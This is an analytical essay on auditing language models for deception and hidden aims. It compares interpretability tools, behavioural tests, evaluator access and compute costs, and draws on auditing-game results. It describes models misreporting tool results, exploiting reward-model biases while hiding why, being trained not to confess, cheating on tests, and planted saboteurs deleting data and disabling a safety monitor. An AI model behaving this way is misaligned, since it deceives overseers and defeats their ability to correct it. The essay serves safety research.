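The graph does not completely clear the model of deception, because it explains why the model wrote 491 but not why the model failed to correct itself after registering the discrepancy. Leaving a statement uncorrected after recognising it as false is arguably a form of concealment, even if nobody planned it. Anthropic also doesn't explain why the model attended more to its earlier calculation than to the tool's output. The model may have treated its own arithmetic as more reliable, but the published analysis doesn't establish this.

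### What graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a subjective estimate from early 2025, and the method has improved since. At that rate, an auditor with 20 suspicious transcripts could have expected to understand about five, and those only in part, because even the published successes capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

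One of the main gaps in the original method was attention. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so it can trace what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that it answered "B" because it had attended to the letter B. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method by expressing how strongly the model attends from one position to another as a sum of contributions from pairs of features. They found that the model was attending to features for correct answers. The extension needs a sparse autoencoder on every layer, which makes graphs depend even more on dictionaries. It also couldn't fully show how the model identified 1945 as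 correct, because error terms hid part of the path.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much these error terms matter in their 18-layer model. With a transcoder of 10 million features, about 80% of the input to the important nodes came from sources they could identify. Only 61% of the influence on the output ran from the prompt through features without passing through an error term. These figures come from ordinary text, and the results can be much worse on unusual text. When the team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and they couldn't trace why the model refused. Auditors often work with odd inputs like this, so averages from ordinary text probably overstate how much they could trace.

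By default, graphs also omit inactive features. If a model lies because something has suppressed the features that normally make it admit a fact, those features won't appear in the graph, and the auditor has to guess which ones to add. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method has a very significant chance of missing a computation that matters for safety. A graph with no sign of deception is therefore only weak evidence that a model is honest.

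### Circuits in the model's own neurons

Researchers built graphs from dictionary features because they believed that a model's neurons were too hard to interpret and that too many took part in any one behaviour. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) challenged the second belief. A circuit is the part of a network that produces a given behaviour, and it is sparse if it has few components.

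Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on grammar, using sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb should be "like", not "likes". They ranked the neurons in the MLP layers by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average values. About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to control its behaviour. Keeping about 200 preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing only those 200 eliminated nearly all of it. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

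Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse for two reasons. Researchers often used the output of an MLP layer, where its neurons are already mixed together, which makes circuits about 100 times larger. They also estimated each neuron's effect with a noisier method that took ten backward passes in this setup, while the newer method takes one.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups. The groups matched those that Lindsey and colleagues had found by using a trained dictionary on a different model. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

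If this holds more widely, auditors can make graphs without training a dictionary, which would save the hundreds or thousands of chip-hours that a transcoder takes. Graphs of neurons also have no error terms from an imperfect dictionary. However, the auditor still needs the model's weights and gradients, as well as descriptions of what each neuron responds to. Arora and colleagues took these descriptions from earlier work that generated them automatically, much as others label dictionary features.

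A few months later, the team also automated much of the work of interpreting the graphs. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group neurons that respond to the same parts of a prompt and have similar effects on the output, then have language models describe each group and score the descriptions. On the capitals task, the automatic descriptions matched human ones at predicting what a group responds to (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and were better at predicting its effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65). The researchers still chose the number of groups by hand. They also used ADAG to find groups of neurons responsible for a model's harmful medical advice in response to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.

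These results weaken the claim that attribution graphs require trained dictionaries, though mostly for grammar and simple facts in fairly small models. Neurons may work less well for something as diffuse as an intention to mislead. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features clearly more interpretable than neurons, but they selected neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues argue that selecting them by their effect on the output would have been a fairer test. Removing the dictionary doesn't make the method specific to deception. It can still trace any behaviour, and having no dictionary to train makes it easier to adopt, both for auditors and for developers investigating other problems, such as arithmetic errors.

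### Finding deception and explaining it

In the Opus 4.6 case, the attribution graph was the last method used. Automated behavioural tests had found that the model misreported tool results, and anyone could see the false statement by comparing the tool's output with the reply. Dictionary features then gave reason to ask whether the misreporting was intentional, and the graph helped to answer that question.

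Lindsey and colleagues similarly used graphs on a model with a planted hidden objective of pleasing reward models (systems that score answers during training) by exploiting their known biases. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same text outside a conversation. This clue came from the feature dictionary, and the graphs then showed how the feature and others like it influenced particular answers, such as a poem followed by an unrequested verse about writing the poem. Suppressing these features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

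On another prompt, the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, in line with one of the biases it had learned to satisfy. The graph showed that most of the push towards "chocolate" came from ordinary recipe features and only a little from the features for pleasing reward models, which the answer alone would not have shown. The recommendation was therefore largely a trained habit. Smith and colleagues make a similar distinction between trained responses and strategic deception, and a graph can help an auditor decide which she is looking at. However, the researchers already knew the planted objective, so this experiment doesn't show that graphs can reveal an unknown one.

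Some researchers are trying to use graphs as detectors. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds compact graphs for individual sentences of a model's written reasoning to detect reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Graphs can therefore be used in detection, but an audit would need them for this only if they caught cases that a probe or a careful reader of the transcript missed.

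Simple experiments can sometimes replace a graph even for explaining a model's behavior. In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for help with a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423 and suggested that the final answer was 4. The model couldn't compute the cosine. The graph showed that it worked backwards from the suggested answer. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. That test needs no access to the model's internals, and it shows that the model relied on the user's hint, though not that it divided by 5.

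On this evidence, audits have needed graphs mainly to explain suspicious behaviour that other methods had already found. Even the Opus 4.6 explanation might not have needed one. The staff could have given the model problems it couldn't solve before calling the tool, then checked whether it reported the tool's wrong answers accurately. Accurate reports would have made the precomputed answer the more likely explanation, though the auditor would have known less about how that answer overrode the tool's result.

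## Access to models, training data, computing power and staff

All the findings about the internals of Claude models described so far came from Anthropic, which doesn't publish their weights or activations. White-box audits need access to this data, whatever tools they use. Most of the strongest models are closed, so auditing their internals usually means working inside the company that builds them, with the same computers and engineers that train the models.

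### What behavioural tests can't rule out

AI laws increasingly call for assurances that outsiders can't check. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. Some call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. They compared the access such evidence would require with the access independent evaluators routinely had. Their scale of access starts with a model's behaviour, then adds the developer's documents, partial access to internals, and full white-box access. Evaluators had too little access to check every claim in each of the seven main cases.

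Their case against behavioural tests is the familiar one that a capable schemer would behave like an honest model. Bayes' rule makes the point precisely:

odds of a hidden aim after testing = odds before × P(clean record | hidden aim) / P(clean record | no hidden aim)

If the model conceals its aim perfectly, both probabilities are the same, and even a million clean tests leave the odds unchanged. If it instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing its aim in each test, independently of the others, it would pass 5,000 tests without a slip only about 0.7% of the time, so a clean record would cut the odds by a factor of about 150. The argument is therefore strongest for models that reliably recognise tests, and much weaker for those that sometimes slip.

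Defenders of behavioural testing point out that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also rely on probabilistic evidence. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the products' operating conditions. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for narrower claims, such as limits on bias.

The same formula applies to white-box tests, which add evidence only if an aim is harder to hide in activations than in behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability can't yet close the gap on its own. They propose a pilot with three checks: a linear probe, a test of which components the behaviour depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, a threshold they base partly on the 2025 deception probe's results. That probe has since done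 far worse on other tests, so reaching 0.95 would be weaker evidence than it seems.

The pilot also covers only claims that a verifier can test on examples, such as whether a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It could not rule out an aim that nobody has thought of. Its checks need access to the model's internals and earlier versions, but not to a dictionary, feature labels or an attribution graph.

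### What outside evaluators could reach in 2026

Most outsiders learn about a closed model's tests from its system card. The Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed one such card in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these relied on Anthropic's internal test systems, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

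Some evaluators got more access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning text.

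Even so, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, argues that such testing couldn't have caught that year's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

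In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The team would check the company's training processes as well as its finished models, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. He committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others followed. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

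On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices using the company's equipment.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Their access varies with the assignment:

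- METR can sample saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and read transcripts and monitoring records from that run.
- Apollo can test selected unreleased models and see relevant training data. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.
- Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These include tests for deception.
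- Goodfire will use its interpretability platform to analyse the models' internals.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

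### Wider access with few new tools

Embedded evaluators can learn a lot without a better feature dictionary. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo, 2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine efforts to align or control it. One is that training didn't reward subversion. An evaluator can check this by reading the training tasks and seeing which behaviour earned rewards, which requires access to records more than to activations. Another is that evaluators would be able to detect subversive reasoning. White-box tools could help with this if models stopped writing their reasoning down.

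Goodfire's assignment is harder to separate from development. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, its main objective is to monitor, debug and align training runs, and its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He says this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI says its researchers will use the findings to improve safety, but fixing a faulty training run could also produce a more capable model. The presence of outside evaluators is therefore weak evidence about spillover, which depends on what they do and who uses the results.

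What evaluators see can also be valuable to rival developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was studying how much AI speeds up AI research, where evidence is unusually sensitive, so an audit for deception might require fewer redactions. Still, the case is direct evidence that access can yield information useful for advancing AI capabilities, even when nobody builds an interpretability tool. Redaction limits how much of that information reaches rivals, but makes the findings harder for readers to check.

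Researchers can avoid ties to developers by auditing open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves. They can then read every activation and publish their findings without asking a developer. Sometimes they can also compare a model with the version from before its final training, but they usually still lack the training data.

Results from open models may not transfer to closed ones. A better method for training probes or a better set of labelled falsehoods could be useful on a closed model, but an auditor would have to retrain the probe on that model's activations. Finding no hidden aim in one company's model provides almost no evidence about another's. Open models are therefore more useful for developing methods than for deciding whether a particular closed model is safe.

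### What the computing costs

Autoencoders that describe activations in words are among the more expensive tools. For the one built for Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips:

1.5 days × 24 hours × 16 chips = 576 GPU-hours

At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, this training would cost about $1,700, excluding the warm start. The training raised variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. The team warns that the whole process could be prohibitively expensive for a frontier model.

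A linear probe needs far less. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. The 2025 recipe used 612 short replies, and at about 40 tokens each, including the instructions, they come to 24,480 tokens. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that makes

2 × 27 billion × 24,480 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations

An H100 sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its peak, would finish in around three seconds, less time than it would take to load the model. The table uses the same method for the other estimates. They are closer to lower limits than to actual use, since they leave out failed runs and time spent waiting for data.

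| Work | Model | H100-hours | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 612 replies | 27 billion parameters | About 0.001 | Estimate |
| Probe, 153,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens | 27 billion | About 6 | Estimate |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer, 500 million tokens | 27 billion | About 20 | Estimate |
| The three checks in the proposed pilot | 7 to 70 billion | 24 | Budget suggested by Seth and Sankarapu |
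| Natural language autoencoder, reinforcement learning only | Gemma-3-27B | 576 | Reported by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Cross-layer transcoder for attribution graphs | Gemma 2 9B | 3,844 | Estimate by Ameisen and colleagues |

Training the natural language autoencoder therefore took 24 times the pilot's whole budget, but a team has to do this only once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released autoencoders for several open models, so an auditor of one of those models doesn't need to train one.

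For very large models, engineering can be a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes training two sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 671 gigabytes, while a machine with eight 80-gigabyte H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. The model therefore has to run across more than one such machine, and researchers have to collect its activations as it runs. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so reading 500 million tokens would take about 26 GPU-hours by the same calculation, not much more than for the 27-billion-parameter model.

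Goodfire used its own system to train the autoencoders and a custom inference engine, which is software that runs a trained model. It gave no figure for GPU-hours. Goodfire also published databases of the text that most strongly activated each feature, because most independent researchers would struggle to run R1. Outsiders can use these databases to study what the features respond to, but they would have to run the model to check which features are active on a new transcript.

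Secure enclaves would let outsiders test a closed model without taking its weights. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments (swapping activations between runs to see which ones matter) feasible in these enclaves for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but don't yet consider full patching feasible for models of 405 billion or more. Comparing a model before and after training would also require the developer to share the earlier weights, which it may regard as commercially sensitive.

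### Systems shared with ordinary training

Developers also use much of the infrastructure behind these costs for ordinary model building, including reinforcement learning software and the clusters that train and run models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thank Anthropic's pretraining and fine-tuning teams for training the models they studied, and its systems team for supporting the cluster. Code for saving activations or training dictionaries is more specialised, but it isn't specific to deception either.

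An audit that runs on an existing cluster takes up chips that another team could have used. The critics' case is stronger when auditors have to improve the shared system. A custom inference engine like Goodfire's could in principle help people run large models faster for other purposes. But free engines such as vLLM could already run R1, so a custom engine could advance capabilities only through improvements those engines lacked.

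### Skills and where people take them

Auditors can learn skills that capability teams also want. An engineer who reads activations from a large model has to understand how the model's computation is divided among chips and how to move large amounts of data without slowing the model down. This knowledge also helps engineers serve models to customers.

Some projects also need custom kernels, small programs that control how a chip carries out a calculation. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features might have only 50 active on a token. If its decoder processes every feature, more than 99.9% of its multiplications are by zero. An engineer can write a kernel that skips them. Developers of models like R1 face a related problem, because each token uses only part of the network and they want to avoid computing the rest.

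Training these tools also teaches people to diagnose training runs. In some early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the explanations turned into garbled text while variance explained kept rising, so anyone watching only that score would have thought the run was going well. The team responded by adding the warm start. People who train language models by reinforcement learning often have to spot the same kind of failure, in which the reward improves while the behaviour gets worse.

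The best-documented signs of demand for these skills are individual cases. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. OpenAI was evidently willing to consider paying a great deal for interpretability staff and technology. But the talks took place while it was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, so its interest was at least partly in safety.

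People also move into safety work. Anthropic plans to reassign more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). This could leave fewer staff for capability work, although engineers who moved back would bring what they had learned. Cammarata's move and Anthropic's plan don't show how often interpretability researchers move to capability teams, or whether those researchers would have learned the same skills elsewhere.

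Safety work can also help a company hire people who never do auditing. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. He also acknowledges that a company at the front of the field speeds up the whole field. If audits contribute to Anthropic's reputation, they could add to capabilities through recruitment, even if they use only a linear probe. This is a plausible effect of doing safety research at a frontier company, but it isn't evidence that detecting deception requires general-purpose interpretability tools.

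## Audits compared with and without interpretability tools

Audits of released models rarely show what the auditor would have found without an interpretability tool, because nobody repeats the audit without it and nobody knows for certain what there was to find. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which an auditor tries to identify a flaw planted in a model organism without being told what the flaw is. If the auditor is an AI agent, researchers can repeat the game hundreds of times with different tools and count the successes with each.

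### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In the broadest comparison of this kind, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (February 2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most replies, while others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

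The team planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour, and then told the model that it was PRISM-4.

Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that, when asked, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The team therefore used two methods to train the models not to confess. For both, an automated interrogator extracted confessions, and a language model rewrote them to remove the admission. The milder method trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies. The harsher one also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and reduced confession rates to about 2% or less.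 Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In all 13 conditions it could chat with the model under investigation and set that model's instructions, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran it 16 times on each model in each condition, for a total of 896 runs per condition.

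### Which tools raised the success rate

| Extra tool | Access it needs | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | Control of the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Control of the chat format | 51.6% |
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | Control of the chat format | 34.5% to 35.0% |
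| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Ordinary chat | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the model continues a fragment of raw text without chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there. These tools beat plain chat only when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and made no difference when the investigator had to write the prompts itself.

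The benchmark also included five white-box tools. Three read activations: a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had already published, an activation oracle, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words they would predict. The other two steer the model by adding a vector to its activations, one to make it more honest and one to make it more likely to confess.

White-box tools helped on the easiest group, the document-trained models with milder training against confession, raising success from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. On the conversation-trained models with the milder training, success stayed at around 34%. On the models with the harsher training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones.

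Honesty steering lowered these averages considerably. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads. On the easiest group, honesty steering scored 11 points below plain chat, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. If it did roughly as badly on each of the other groups, the other four were only about a point below plain chat on the models with the harsher training. White-box tools therefore probably did little harm there, but they didn't help either. The activation oracle and confession steering produced most of the gains on easier models, while the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens added little on any group.

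The lead of the black-box tools is also uneven. Text completion with a helper found 86.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models with the milder training and 82.6% in those with the harsher training. This makes sense, because a model that has learned about its own behaviour from documents may reproduce them when asked to continue one. The method's overall score of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. On the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with the harsher training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

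With one model, a sparse autoencoder helped the investigator but wasn't necessary. The model had learned to express scepticism about AI regulation when someone discussed specific legislation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 each with text completion and prefilling with a helper. The sparse autoencoder's result may also overstate its usefulness, because this was one of 12 models on which the researchers had tuned their tools.

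In another respect, the comparison was unfair to the tools that read activations. They returned results only for a fixed set of 50 generic prompts, so the investigator couldn't apply them to a reply that had made it suspicious. Anthropic's staff usually start with an odd transcript and then examine the activations behind it. The helper models weren't limited to fixed prompts and could tailor theirs to hints from the investigator.

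### Evidence that the investigator failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour, without involving the investigator. Tools that did well on this check often failed to improve the investigator's success rate. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent sometimes barely used the tool it was given. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. Other tools distracted the agent from methods that would have worked. For example, it found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with plain chat, but in only 37 when Petri's transcripts were available. The transcripts mostly covered opportunities for sabotage, and the agent used many of its questions to follow them up. They did help with deference to users who are wrong, which the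 agent found in 41 runs with the transcripts and 17 without.

The agent also had trouble turning a clue into the right guess. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the truth, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent also misread some black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, it mistook this for flattery.

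Because of this gap, AuditBench could underestimate how much the tools would help a better investigator. A human expert, or a more capable agent than one based on Haiku 4.5, might have realised what the programming features meant. The gap is also a reason to be careful with demonstrations in which researchers who know the answer point to a feature that matches it.

### Better white-box tools on the same models

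Later work has shown that white-box tools scored low partly because of how the researchers had built them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested improved honesty steering on AuditBench's document-trained models. It used new examples to find the honesty direction and applied that direction differently. The investigator found 83% to 91% of the behaviours with the new steering, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the benchmark's original honesty steering. That is about as good as text completion with a helper, but the test left out the conversation-trained models, on which every tool had struggled.

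Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in about 600 copies of Llama and trained one small set of added weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to AuditBench's models, which were not used to train it. The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. The last two figures differ from those in the current version of AuditBench. Its researchers found an error in the data for the harsher training, retrained the affected models and reran their experiments, so the adapter's lead might not hold on the corrected models.

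Both tools require the model's weights or activations, but neither uses a dictionary, feature labels or an attribution graph. Honesty steering needs contrasting examples of honest and dishonest text, much as a linear probe does. The adapter needs hundreds of models with known behaviours, which take considerable resources to make but are mainly useful for auditing. On these models, an auditor can therefore benefit greatly from access to internals without a catalogue of everything a model represents.

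### A model trained to please its graders

In AuditBench, the investigator has to name a behaviour. Finding the aim behind many behaviours is harder, and the best test of this uses the model that recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. To make this model, Anthropic first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which lists 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide why it did so. The model also exploited the five biases it had not been trained to exploit, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of seeking high scores, not only 47 separate habits.

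In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams tried to work out what was wrong with this model. The three with access to the model's internals and a sample of its training data succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Because it lacked both the internals and the data, its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered, but the successful teams all made their breakthrough by finding the documents about reward models.

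The fastest team won after one researcher spent 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the active features and found one that responded to the incriminating documents. Anthropic found the documents equally well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, so the autoencoder may not have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding, as it had appeared to.

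The sparse autoencoder had an advantage when the auditor started from an odd reply, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate. Searching the data for similar text returned only more recipes. Some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model biases, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

Anthropic repeated the game in July 2025 with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers considered both interpretability and data search key to winning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed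 with one trained on text that left out the invented documents.

The successful dictionary may therefore have worked largely as an index to the training data. If so, it was least useful to the auditors who would need it most, because they wouldn't have the incriminating documents required to train it. An auditor who has those documents can search them directly.

Results from an open copy of the model are slightly more hopeful for generic dictionaries. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it more thoroughly against confession. On the original model, user sampling exposed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking the model to complete a description of its own odd behaviour did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero on the copy. Yet a published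 dictionary that had not been trained on the invented documents contained a feature that became active when the model quoted country populations, recommended films or exploited several other biases.

This feature also responds to chemistry terms and other technical text. The researchers who noticed its connection to the biases already knew the answer, and they didn't run an audit, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped someone without that knowledge. On the same copy of the model, the introspection adapter raised the number of biases the model disclosed from 2 to 16 out of 52, but the model's answers never mentioned that it was trying to score highly with a reward model.

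### Finding the aim without the training data

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an agent could find the aim when neither the agent nor its tools had access to the incriminating documents. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text, then gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 various combinations of tools. Anthropic reports that agents with the natural language autoencoder found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without it succeeded in under 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools.

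In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to do something odd, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and read explanations of the model's activations throughout the reply. Some of these explanations described the behaviour as a case of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the reason the model added it, so it gave the agent little information beyond what was already in the recipe.

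This is the best evidence so far that finding a hidden aim can depend on a general-purpose tool. But it comes from a single planted aim, and several choices made that aim easier to find with the tool. The researchers applied the tool at a layer where earlier work on this model had located a feature for reward-model biases, and it didn't reveal the aim at the later layer they normally used.

The verbaliser was a copy of the model under investigation, so it also started with what that model had learned about the fictional study, even though the verbaliser's own training text never mentioned the study. This is a fair setup, because a developer could do the same with a real model. But the result comes partly from eliciting learned information from a copy of the model, which is close to what user sampling and introspection adapters do.

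The grading may also have favoured the tool. The 2025 rules gave too little credit to reports that showed the model's awareness of the biases through its internals, so the researchers added a clause to reward that kind of evidence. The change was reasonable, because such a report can be correct. Two of the researchers also graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until the automatic grader agreed with them. But the new clause is most likely to help agents with a tool that describes internals in words.

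A success rate of 12% to 15% would be more useful than it sounds if an auditor could recognise a correct report. With ten independent runs at 13%, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

compared with at most 26% at a rate of 3%. On average, though, nearly nine of the ten reports would be wrong, and on a real model nobody has an answer key. The auditor would have to test each proposed aim, for example by checking whether it predicts behaviour that no one has yet observed.

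Access to the training data changed the result. Agents that could search the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder gave them no benefit and was almost a distraction. Agents that could search all of the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. The autoencoder did help these agents.

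Developers may benefit from the natural language autoencoder even though they can search their own training data. Searching worked here because a small set of documents spelled out the biases. If a model picked up an aim from the rewards for thousands of ordinary tasks, there might be no such document to find. An auditor would then be closer to the condition without data, where the autoencoder made the most difference.

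### Audits that rely on transcripts

Auditors may not need any of these tools to catch a model that doesn't try to hide its aims. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to conceal the sabotage. An automated agent then produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each of the three saboteurs and two harmless models, and a researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

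He identified all five correctly without any tool that reads activations. In one transcript, a saboteur "repaired" a crashing safety monitor by making its detection functions return nothing. In another, the model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

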